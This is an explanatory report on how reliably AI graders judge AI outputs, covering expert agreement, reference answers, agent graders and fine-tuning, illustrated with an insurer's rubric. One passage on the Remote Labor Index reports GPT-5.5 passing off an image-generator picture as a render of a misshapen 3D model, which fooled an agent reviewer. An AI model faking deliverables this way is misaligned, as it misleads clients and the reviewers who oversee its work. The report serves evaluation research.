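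In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) graded answers to 615 questions from business-school cases. Their pipeline turns each instructor's solution into a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, marks every item as met or not. The score is the share of items met. To check the scores, three people with experience of business-school grading each wrote their own checklists and scored the same ten answers before they saw the grader's work.

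The rank correlation between the human scores and the grader's was 0.54, where 1 would mean they put the answers in the same order. The grader's score was within ten percentage points of a human's 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for two humans. With three people and ten answers, there were at most 30 comparisons of each kind, so the difference comes to about two comparisons, which is too few to show whether the grader was worse than a person. On average, the grader was 6.4 points more lenient.

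The same people judged the grader far more favourably after seeing its scores and reasoning. They rated 96% of its scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they preferred its score to their own or thought the two equivalent.

This endorsement is weaker evidence than independent scoring because the expert only has to decide whether a grade is defensible, not choose one. Suppose an expert scoring alone would give an answer 50%, and the grader gives it 70%. The expert may find the grader's reasons fair and endorse the grade, even though, with a pass mark of 60%, the expert's own score would have failed the answer. The grader's reasons may also draw the expert's attention to what the grader checked and away from what it missed.

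The only score that drew a rejection was for an answer that the annotators themselves had scored anywhere from 0% to 100%. No grade could have been close to all of their scores, yet there was only one rejection. Endorsement is still useful evidence, because an expert may learn from the grader's reasons that they overlooked a point, and a comparison of scores alone would count the disagreement as the grader's mistake. The annotators also gave their own scores first, which makes it less likely that they simply deferred.

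Patel and colleagues also used three small graders from different developers to grade answers from three leading models. The graders ranked the three models in the same overall order, but on individual questions two graders gave the same order only 35% of the time. Individual errors can average out over 615 questions, so a grader may be good enough to compare systems on a large set of answers but poor at determining whether any one answer should be released.

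The weakest results come from research planning. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model may have been close to guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest public models, scored below it.

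### Judging against explicit criteria

Agreement between graders and experts is much higher when experts have already decided what the grader should look for. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested AI agents on 200 professional tasks that involve reading blueprints, X-rays, maps and similar files. Each task has an average of about 71 criteria, each stating a value, tolerance or property that the work must have. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, can open the finished files, look at the pages and run code to inspect their contents.

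For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently marked one piece of work pass or fail on each selected criterion, without knowing which model had produced it. The researchers measured agreement with GDPval's formula, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is the share that match, and weighted criteria by importance. The grader agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Kappa between the grader and the experts was 0.91.

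The grader tended to be too lenient. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed, and failed 2.1% of the criteria that most experts passed. In some of the wrong passes, it gave credit for a correct value that appeared somewhere in the work even though the final answer was different.

An error rate of 3.8% per criterion would produce two or three wrong verdicts on a typical piece of work with 71 criteria. So few errors hardly affect an average, and the grader's overall task scores had a correlation of 0.966 with the experts'. But the errors would matter a great deal under a rule like the insurer's, where one failed criterion rejects the whole output. Singh and colleagues don't report how often work passes every criterion, partly because a single grading error could reverse the result. Their comparison with experts covered mainly the more important criteria, so the error rate for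 minor formatting checks may differ.

The experts' near-unanimity comes from the rubric. An expert had spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, solving the problem and writing criteria that set which figures mattered and how far off they could be. The 96.2% shows that a general-purpose model can check finished work against those decisions, but not that it could have made those decisions, or that a professional would accept any work that meets all the criteria. For example, METR's software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed every test.

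*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found a similar pattern, with exceptions. Median agreement with experts was 83% across the thirteen studies that reported it. The median kappa was 0.78 across ten studies, and the median correlation was 0.69 across thirteen. In one study, a grader checked 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts 89% of the time. In another, which graded mental-health counselling on more subjective criteria, agreement was 73%. These figures don't measure how often experts agree with each other, so some of that difference may come from disagreement among the counsellors.

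The lowest agreement rate in the review, 66%, came from a seemingly factual task in which GPT-5.2 judged whether a link between a biomedical term and a standard concept was correct, too broad, too narrow or wrong. Four labels leave more room for disagreement than two, but the task also requires knowledge that the grader wasn't given. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

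A general-purpose grader can also do surprisingly well. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, had a correlation of 0.938 with experts on one part of a rubric for psychological safety, although GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.483 on counselling replies graded for five kinds of safety. A grader can correlate highly with experts and still be consistently too lenient, so 0.938 doesn't mean that DeepSeek-R1 and the experts would pass the same replies.

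The review also shows that a grader's agreement rate can depend heavily on how agreement with experts is defined. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A grader is more likely to match at least one expert when there are more experts and when they disagree more. If the experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them. An organisation that reads "83% agreement with experts" in a vendor's report should find out which comparison produced the figure.

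### Harder questions with a full marking guide

Exam marking is a useful test because the rubric is already detailed and the questions vary in difficulty. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three instructors independently marked 1,200 answers from second-year computing students, who had to write short Linux commands. Four models marked the same answers with and without the instructors' rubric, which listed acceptable solutions and the deductions for common mistakes.

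The instructors' intraclass correlation with each other was 0.949. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 0.888 with the rubric and 0.829 without it. The comparison is somewhat favourable to the models, because the instructors' figure falls if one of them is consistently stricter than another, while the version of the correlation used for the models ignores any constant difference. The instructors typically differed by 0.028 points and Gemini differed from their consensus by 0.100, on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points.

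Models agreed less with instructors as the level of the question rose. The lowest of the four levels covers commands that only display information, and the highest covers tasks such as stopping running programs and copying files between machines. Each question is placed at the higher of two ratings, one for how much a student has to understand and one for how much the command can change the system. A command may therefore rank high because it is dangerous to run, even if an answer to it is easy to mark, so the drop in agreement doesn't show that higher-level questions need more judgment to mark.

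### Why agreement varies so much

The rows below use different measures, so figures are directly comparable only within a row. The Linux row is a partial exception because its two figures come from slightly different versions of the same statistic.

| Study and verdict | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues: pass or fail on stated criteria | 96.2% | 99.8% |
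| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues: marks for Linux commands, with rubric | 0.888 | 0.949 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues: better of two pieces of work | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Szymanski and colleagues: better of two answers on diet | 68% | 75% |
| Szymanski and colleagues: better of two answers on mental health | 64% | 72% |
| Patel and colleagues: scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| Baig, Joren and Benton: better of two research proposals | 60% | 77% (estimated) |

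One explanation is that agreement is high where someone has reduced fitness for purpose to facts a grader can check, and lower where the verdict rests on professional judgment that nobody has written down. The column for experts supports this. MKA and GDPval both concern demanding professional work and use the same agreement formula, yet agreement between experts is 99.8% in MKA and 70.8% in GDPval. The quality of the grader can't explain this gap, because these figures compare experts only with each other. The experts in MKA checked whether the work contained a particular value, while those in GDPval judged which piece of work was better overall.

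Unwritten judgment also seems to reduce graders' agreement more than experts'. After a rough correction for guessing, the grader in MKA reached about 91% of the experts' level of agreement. The same calculation gives about 75% for GDPval, 72% for the dietitians, 64% for the psychologists and 37% for the research proposals. This order fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because the studies also differ in their graders, subjects and form of verdict.

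The Linux study is a cleaner test because the same models marked the same answers with and without the written rubric. The rubric raised every model's intraclass correlation by 0.05 to 0.07. That supports the explanation, though the gain is modest and comes from a subject where answers are fairly objective.

Differences in grader strength probably explain some of the variation. GPT-4 graded the dietitians' pairs in 2024, and a current model might do better on them. But strength can't explain all of it, since graders in the second half of 2026 produced both the best and the worst results in the table. On the research proposals, newer models did no better than older ones. In the Linux study, once all four models had the rubric, the best and worst were only 0.044 apart, less than the rubric added to any one of them.

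Difficulty matters too, but work that is hard to do isn't always hard to grade. The tasks in MKA are hard, and the best model met only 73% of the weighted criteria, but grading them was comparatively easy because the criteria contained the answers. In the Linux study, agreement fell on the more complex commands even though the models had a detailed rubric. A grader that has to work out what a long command would do can get it wrong, no matter how good the rubric is.

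Disagreement among experts limits how well any grader can appear to do, but it doesn't explain why graders agree with experts less often than experts agree with each other. If each pair of diet answers has a right choice and the dietitians make independent mistakes, their 75% agreement means that each is right about 85% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example. A grader that was always right would then agree with a dietitian 85% of the time, not just 75%. GPT-4's 68% agreement with the dietitians would mean it is right about 75% of the time.

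That calculation fails if the dietitians disagree because they value different things, for example if one puts accuracy first and another simplicity. A better model won't help then, because there is no single right choice for a grader to find. The organisation has to decide which view it wants, and can then write it down for the grader.

The evidence therefore favours a narrower version of the explanation, in which results depend on whether the grader can settle a criterion with the material and knowledge it has. It may be unable to do so even when the criterion sounds factual, as with the biomedical terms. The insurer's rule about citing the right clause is likely to work well once the rubric names the clause for each kind of claim. If the insurer also wanted replies to be considerate towards someone whose home has just flooded, it should expect results closer to those for counselling.

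Even with more criteria, a checklist score generally ignores false or unsupported statements on matters outside the checklist, as Patel and colleagues point out. An insurer's reply to a customer with flood damage could meet every criterion and still give her the wrong deadline for sending in photographs. If the grader and a claims handler both followed the rubric, they would agree that the reply passes despite the error.

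## Giving the grader reference answers, files and tools

A grader can judge only what it can check, and a model's general knowledge doesn't include the terms of one customer's policy. If the grader has the policy, it can easily catch the wrong deadline for photographs, because the policy contains the right one. Sending the grader only the output is cheapest, but an organisation can also include the documents the output should agree with, a reference answer, or tools for gathering evidence.

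### The output alone

A grader that sees only the output, or the output and the user's request, can catch faults that are visible in the text, such as a rude tone, a promise of payment or two statements that contradict each other. This setup needs no preparation, and each grade uses only the tokens in the output and the instructions. The grader can't reliably catch an output that reads well but contradicts a document the grader hasn't seen.

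In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost. A grader that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same grader also received the passages, it pointed out that the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

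Graders without a reference answer tend to be generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested graders in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, and on a subset that people had also marked, the changes generally agreed with the human judgments. They recommend that anyone planning to grade without references first grade a sample with them, to see how much the verdicts change. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar problem with numerical ratings, which clustered near the top of the scale because most answers look strong in isolation.

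A prompt that asks for errors can instead make the grader flag correct outputs. Kumar and colleagues had a grader look for errors in news summaries without giving it the articles. It flagged 80% of the correct sentences, so a low pass rate from such a grader is no more trustworthy than a high one.

### The output with its source documents

Kumar and colleagues tested how much source documents help by running the same three models as graders on 1,100 factual claims, with and without the document that each claim should agree with. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims that a grader flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest,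 Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scored far lower without the documents than Gemini did with them.

An organisation with a limited budget should therefore usually pay for better material before a better model. Suppose the insurer grades 10,000 replies and attaches a 10,000-token policy to each. At the prices Kumar and colleagues list, the policy text costs an extra $30 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $500 with Opus 4.8.

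The grader may not need the whole policy. In a test on answers written from retrieved passages, a grader given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the grader to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the grader missed very few extra errors. In these tests, a model decided whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked, so the exact figures are less certain than those for the 1,100 claims.

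Giving the grader the wrong document can be worse than giving it none. With no source, the grader raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. The right source reduced that to 7.5, but the source for a different question increased it to 20.9. Even the right source may help little if it is long. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

A grader without the right material can also make a system's work worse if the system revises it on the grader's advice. Kumar and colleagues had models revise responses to prompts with requirements that a program could check. After feedback from a grader that had seen neither the prompt nor the requirements, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. An instruction to revise, with no feedback, raised it to 87%. Few organisations would give a grader so little, but revised answers were also worse than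 the originals in a more realistic question-answering test, where the grader saw the question and lacked only the source.

A grader can't use source documents to check events they don't record. For example, the policy sets out what the insurer covers, but it doesn't show whether the assistant passed a case to a member of staff.

### A reference answer

A reference answer lets the grader compare two texts instead of solving the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and another 40 questions on maths and reasoning came from MT-Bench. Human annotators marked 1,200 answers by six models as correct or incorrect. Five models then graded the answers with no reference, with a reference the grader had written itself, and with a human-written reference.

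Human-written references improved every grader's agreement with the annotators. The gain was largest on questions that the grader had got wrong when it answered them itself. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the annotators when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
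| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference helped only when that answer was right, and did harm otherwise. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) likewise reports that a grader using its own answer as the reference gets better at spotting wrong answers if its own is right, but penalises correct answers if it isn't. Self-written references are therefore a poor choice for hard questions unless someone checks them.

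The gain from human references is probably somewhat smaller in practice. The professionals who marked the finance answers had the same references, which favours any grader that also received them. The researchers also left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

A good reference can make up for a weaker grader. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), withholding the answer key for 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials hurt grading more than switching graders did. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast graders called decision models on JudgeBench, where each question has a correct answer. With a reference, eleven scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically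 indistinguishable from a much more capable Claude Opus model.

The main drawback of reference answers is the time experts spend preparing them. The finance questions and their answers took about an hour per pair to write, clean and verify. Experts can save some of that time by checking answers drafted by a model. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that people had verified, and 0.46 when given no reference.

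### When a reference does harm

Checking the references is essential. On the same questions, kappa fell to 0.21 when the researchers used references to which people had deliberately added mistakes. References can also contain unintended mistakes. Of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Many teams had used the benchmark with those references for years.

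A correct reference can do harm too, if it is only one of many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues gave a grader sentences from news summaries, some with factual errors, and varied what else it saw:

| Material given with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| A good reference summary | about 95% | 85% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
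| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% |

Giving the grader a good summary along with the article more than doubled the false alarms. The researchers think this happens because two good summaries select different facts from the same article, so the grader flags a sentence that the article supports if the reference leaves that fact out. The result comes from one grader and one collection of summaries, but it held up in two repeat runs.

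The effect reversed on factual questions with a single right answer. The same grader's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with the source added, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead of the source. Other studies fit this distinction. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, on a test of following precise instructions, one decision model was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where each legal question came with an official answer, the grader rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted but passed only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the grader required.

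A grader may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told graders to mark answers against whatever reference they received. When they swapped references at random for others of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected answers that matched the new reference. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem. GPT-5 was much less affected, losing at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets of questions.

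Krumdick and colleagues saw some graders correctly overrule mistaken references. But overruling is harmful when the reference reflects a rule specific to the organisation. For example, if the insurer gives customers 60 days to report a loss, a grader that has learned that 30 is normal may mark a correct reply wrong. Random swaps create far stranger conflicts than this, so GPT-4o's drop probably overstates the danger. The insurer should still include some of its unusual rules when it tests a grader.

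*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from German public-law exams, tests its graders with a check that takes almost no extra work. For each case, the graders also mark three control answers: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A grader that gives the reference solution a low mark, or either of the others a high mark, isn't using the material properly.

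### An agent that gathers its own evidence

Some evidence is hard to attach in advance, such as whether a program runs or what a 3D model looks like from behind. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that search, run code and inspect files before they reach a verdict. Such a grader can catch code that crashes, a spreadsheet total that doesn't match its formula, or a citation to a page that doesn't exist. It can still miss faults in files it can't open properly or doesn't check.

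Agents cost more because each check can require another request to a model, and the organisation must give the agent secure access to files and software. A comparison of several agents by You and colleagues also found that they did not consistently improve on ordinary graders on benchmarks of human preferences. Those benchmarks seldom require outside evidence, so they are a weak test of what agents are for. Among 34 tool-using graders in the survey, the most common tools were running code and searching, while operating software through its on-screen interface was rare.

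One experiment centered on using software and was run on the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

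This reviewing is expensive, so the test's other developer, the Center for AI Safety, built an agent to do it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports the results. The agent opened both sets of files in real applications, inspected them as a client would and decided whether to accept the AI's work. The team adjusted a single threshold until the agent's overall acceptance rate matched that of human reviewers, 3.3%, on work by four earlier systems. It then used the same threshold on two newer models:

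| Work by | Accepted by people | Accepted by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The agent accepted about 2.9 times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, and about 2.3 times as many of Opus 4.8's. By these figures, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and the agent accepted 43. Even if the agent accepted all 15 that people did, its other 28 acceptances were wrong. Across a range of reasonable thresholds, the Center for AI Safety puts the ratios at roughly 3 for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 for Opus 4.8.

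The match on the earlier systems was weaker evidence than it looked. The team could adjust the threshold until the agent accepted the right number of projects, but those were not necessarily the right projects. Nearly all the earlier work was unacceptable, so it barely tested whether the threshold could separate good work from work that was almost good enough. The newer models probably produced more work that was almost good enough. They may also have produced work whose faults an AI reviewer tends to miss, because the Center had added a critic agent, and the working agent revised each project until the critic approved it.

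One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an agent can be fooled. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture that software computes from a 3D model, so it should show the room the client would get. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the 3D model.

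A grader that looked only at the picture could easily accept it, because it looked convincing. To catch the fake, a grader had to open the 3D file and see that the picture could not have come from a room of that shape. The Center for AI Safety argues that current agents are weakest at this kind of software use, so an agent that grades such work has many of the same limits as the agents that produce it. Access to the file is therefore not enough if the grader can't use the software well.

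The agent was still useful for comparing models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, and it placed both new models above the earlier ones. But it was much less accurate about the size of the differences. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's, while the agent accepted only 5% more.

Access to files works better when the grader also has precise criteria. Singh and colleagues' grader had both and reached near-expert agreement on professional tasks. The Remote Labor Index agent had the client's brief and a professional's finished work, but it had to judge overall whether a client would accept the work, and the professional's version was only one of many acceptable designs. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gap between their results comes from the criteria.

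### What the insurer's grader needs

The insurer doesn't have to choose one option for the whole rubric. Its three criteria need different material:

| Criterion | Reply and customer's message | Policy text | Claim record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the clause that governs the loss | Shows which clause the reply cites | Needed to check the clause's wording and scope | Needed for the cause of the loss and the version of the policy that the customer holds |
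| Does not promise payment | Enough for most replies | Needed when the reply quotes a clause that begins "we will pay" | Not needed |
| Refers injuries to a member of staff | Enough if the customer mentions the injury in this message | Not needed | Needed if she mentioned it earlier, and to confirm that the referral took place |

The first criterion needs the most care, because a grader with the wrong version of the policy could fail correct replies and pass incorrect ones. A short program can look up the customer's policy version and the cause of the loss, then send the grader the relevant clauses and their clause numbers. The insurer should also include any deadlines that apply, or the grader can't catch a reply that gives the wrong date for sending in photographs.

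A sample reply would be a poor reference here, because claims handlers could write many acceptable replies to the same customer. The clause number is a better reference because it usually has a single right value.

The insurer probably doesn't need an agent for most of this work. An agent might be worth its cost when the answer depends on photographs, repair estimates or a long case file, and the insurer can't predict which of them will matter. For the third criterion, ordinary code is enough to check whether a referral exists. If the assistant tells the customer with the injured wrist that a colleague will call her, the code can look for the referral in the claim record and fail the reply if there isn't one.

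## Training a grader on the deployment's own data

Even with the right clauses and claim records, the insurer's grader may judge some replies differently from the claims handlers. An experienced handler might fail "This is the sort of damage your policy is there for" because it hints at payment, even though it names no sum or date. If the handlers have already marked several thousand replies, the insurer could use those marked replies to fine-tune the grader, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The grader might then learn the handlers' standard without anyone having to write down every rule.

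### How fine-tuning works

The training examples are outputs with expert verdicts, along with whatever else the grader will see in use. Three methods are common:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model each example with the right verdict, and usually an explanation. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model becomes more likely to write that text.
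- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two gradings of each example, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. It makes the right grading more likely relative to the wrong one.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own gradings and earns a reward when its verdict matches the expert's. The training makes rewarded gradings more likely, and nobody has to supply explanations.

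Teams often combine these methods. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade pairs of answers with a known better answer. If GPT-4o chose the better answer whichever came first, they used its explanation as an example for supervised training. Otherwise, they had the partly trained model grade the pair several times and used its right and wrong attempts as examples for DPO. On RewardBench, a public test of graders, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 87.7 after the supervised stage and 92.7 after both, compared with 86.7 for GPT-4o.

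The verdicts in the training data can come from experts or from a larger model. A larger model can label tens of thousands of outputs cheaply, but the trained grader also learns the larger model's mistakes, including any preference for outputs from its own model family.

### What training can gain

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) set the pattern for much of the later work with *JudgeLM*. They had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to about 100,000 questions and explain its scores, then trained models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on the results. The smallest could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight data-centre chips. Agreement with GPT-4 exceeded 90%, which they note is higher than the 82% maximum between humans on MT-Bench, but a grader that closely copies GPT-4 is only as good as GPT-4.

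*How2Everything* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter grader that checks how-to instructions for serious faults and was trained on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. The grader agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the majority of human annotators 80.5% of the time.

Grading 7,000 examples with GPT-5 itself cost about $15, so 10,000 insurance replies would cost about $21, and training a grader would save the insurer very little. The saving matters far more to LinkedIn, whose search-grading system produces more than ten million verdicts a day. Le, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that they trained smaller models to copy a prompted grader at 1/92 of the cost.

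An organisation can also save money by prompting a small model without training it. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the reference verdicts almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks. Some other small models were much weaker outside maths. Trained or not, a small open model also lets the organisation keep customers' data in-house, and it doesn't change when a vendor updates its service.

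Evidence is mixed on whether training brings a grader closer to local experts. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used physicians' ratings of 200 AI-written summaries of patient records, with 160 for training and development and 40 for testing. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with the physicians (intraclass correlation) from 0.332 to 0.560. But o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model given only instructions and five examples, reached 0.818 at about five cents per summary. Mixtral 8×22B, a larger open model, gained little from more than 24 hours of training.

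The training set had only 160 summaries, so this result doesn't rule out larger gains from thousands of labels. However, many organisations have no more expert labels than this study used. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found supervised fine-tuning in only 11 of 49 studies.

Training on more data worked better in Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*. The model there decides whether a home-care agency should contact a caregiver about a shift. It isn't a grader of AI outputs, but it gives the same kind of yes-or-no verdict. Wang trained Qwen3 8B on 11,621 decisions that GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, had made in live use. A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made which decision:

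| | GPT-5.4-nano, prompted | Qwen3 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the scheduler | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Approved, among candidates the scheduler would reject | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Rejected, among candidates the scheduler would approve | 9.8% | 2.4% |

The trained model cost about a seventh as much and was slightly more accurate, but it approved more candidates that the scheduler would have rejected, possibly because Wang had left out of the training data any rejections that lacked a clear justification. For an insurer, passing a bad reply is worse than failing a good one, so it could reasonably prefer the less accurate model.

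Training can also reduce known biases. To counter position bias, Zhu and colleagues added each training pair a second time with the answers swapped, so that position no longer predicted the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared trained graders with the models they started from. For one 3-billion-parameter grader, a measure of inconsistent verdicts fell from 0.530 to 0.245.

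### Fitting the training set too closely

A grader can improve on its own kind of data and get worse at everything else. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four published graders on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to choose between two answers, and Prometheus had learned to score one answer at a time. The table leaves out the fourth, Auto-J. The first two columns of results show accuracy, and the last shows correlation with the reference scores:

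| Grader | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.417 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.742 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on the kind of task it was trained for but did very badly when comparing pairs of answers. Much of that failure was due to the format, since its accuracy rose to 54.2% and 45.3% when it scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores. GPT-4 had an advantage on JudgeLM's pairs because it had also supplied the labels, but people had labelled PandaLM's pairs.

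Huang and colleagues also tested graders on pairs in which the wrong answer looked better, for instance because it was longer or more fluent. The trained graders chose the right answer 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the grader and the set of pairs, while GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the trained graders were favoring the answer that looked better.

Some of the graders also seemed to have stopped following instructions. When the researchers told Auto-J to judge only whether answers to questions were factual, its accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 59.6% under its usual general prompt. Auto-J could still follow some instructions, since a specific prompt raised its accuracy on a safety test from 71.8% to 86.9%.

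Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each grader's training data to find out what that training had produced. The first was Vicuna 7B, a language model that wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a new final layer that could only output a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about one twentieth the size that classifies text and can't hold a conversation.

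On JudgeLM's test set, the three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. They were also close on PandaLM's and Prometheus's sets, and DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's, probably because many of those texts were too long for it. The models' verdicts were also similar. On Prometheus's test set, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned grader is essentially a classifier fitted to one task. The experiment supports part of this conclusion, because the ability to write and follow instructions added almost nothing on familiar data. But three models trained on the same labels should agree even if they have learned something general. The evidence against general learning comes from the cross-tests, which used the published graders, not these three models.

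Those graders are from 2023, but later studies have found similar problems. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested several ready-made specialist graders on custom criteria. On average, each did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size with a basic prompt. A grader that someone else trained may therefore not apply an insurer's own rules.

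The effect of training may depend on the grader's size. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), training improved small graders on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. Graders with 70 billion parameters, which have more general ability to lose, improved on familiar data but got worse on unfamiliar data, and their scores became more inflated as training went on.

### When questions and responses change

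A grader's input combines a question with a response. The questions may change because the insurer's customers start asking about a new product, and the responses may change because the insurer upgrades the model behind its assistant. Both are distribution shift, a difference between the cases a grader was trained or tested on and the cases it now grades. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the two kinds of shift separately in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

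The researchers used competition maths problems from DeepScaleR and multiple-choice questions in 14 fields from MMLU-Pro. Nine models, which fell into a weak group and a strong group, answered each question 20 times. On the maths problems, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time, while the strong models, which were mostly newer or larger, were right 42% to 50% of the time. The researchers used the weak group's responses to represent today's systems and the strong group's to represent future ones.

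Each test pair had a right and a wrong response from the same model. A grader got credit only if it chose the right one in both orders, so independent guesses would score 25%. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, and trained each with SFT, DPO and a combination of the two. For each method, they trained one grader on weak responses and another on strong responses to the same questions. They then defined two measures:

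FutureProof = (weak-trained grader's accuracy on strong responses) − (its accuracy on weak responses)

RefreshAdvantage = (strong-trained grader's accuracy on strong responses) − (weak-trained grader's accuracy on strong responses)

For example, the weak-trained version of Mistral 24B with the combined method scored 71.4% on weak responses and 65.2% on strong ones, so its FutureProof was −6.2 points. The strong-trained version scored 71.1% on strong responses, which gives a RefreshAdvantage of 5.9 points. The results for maths questions that weren't in the training data were:

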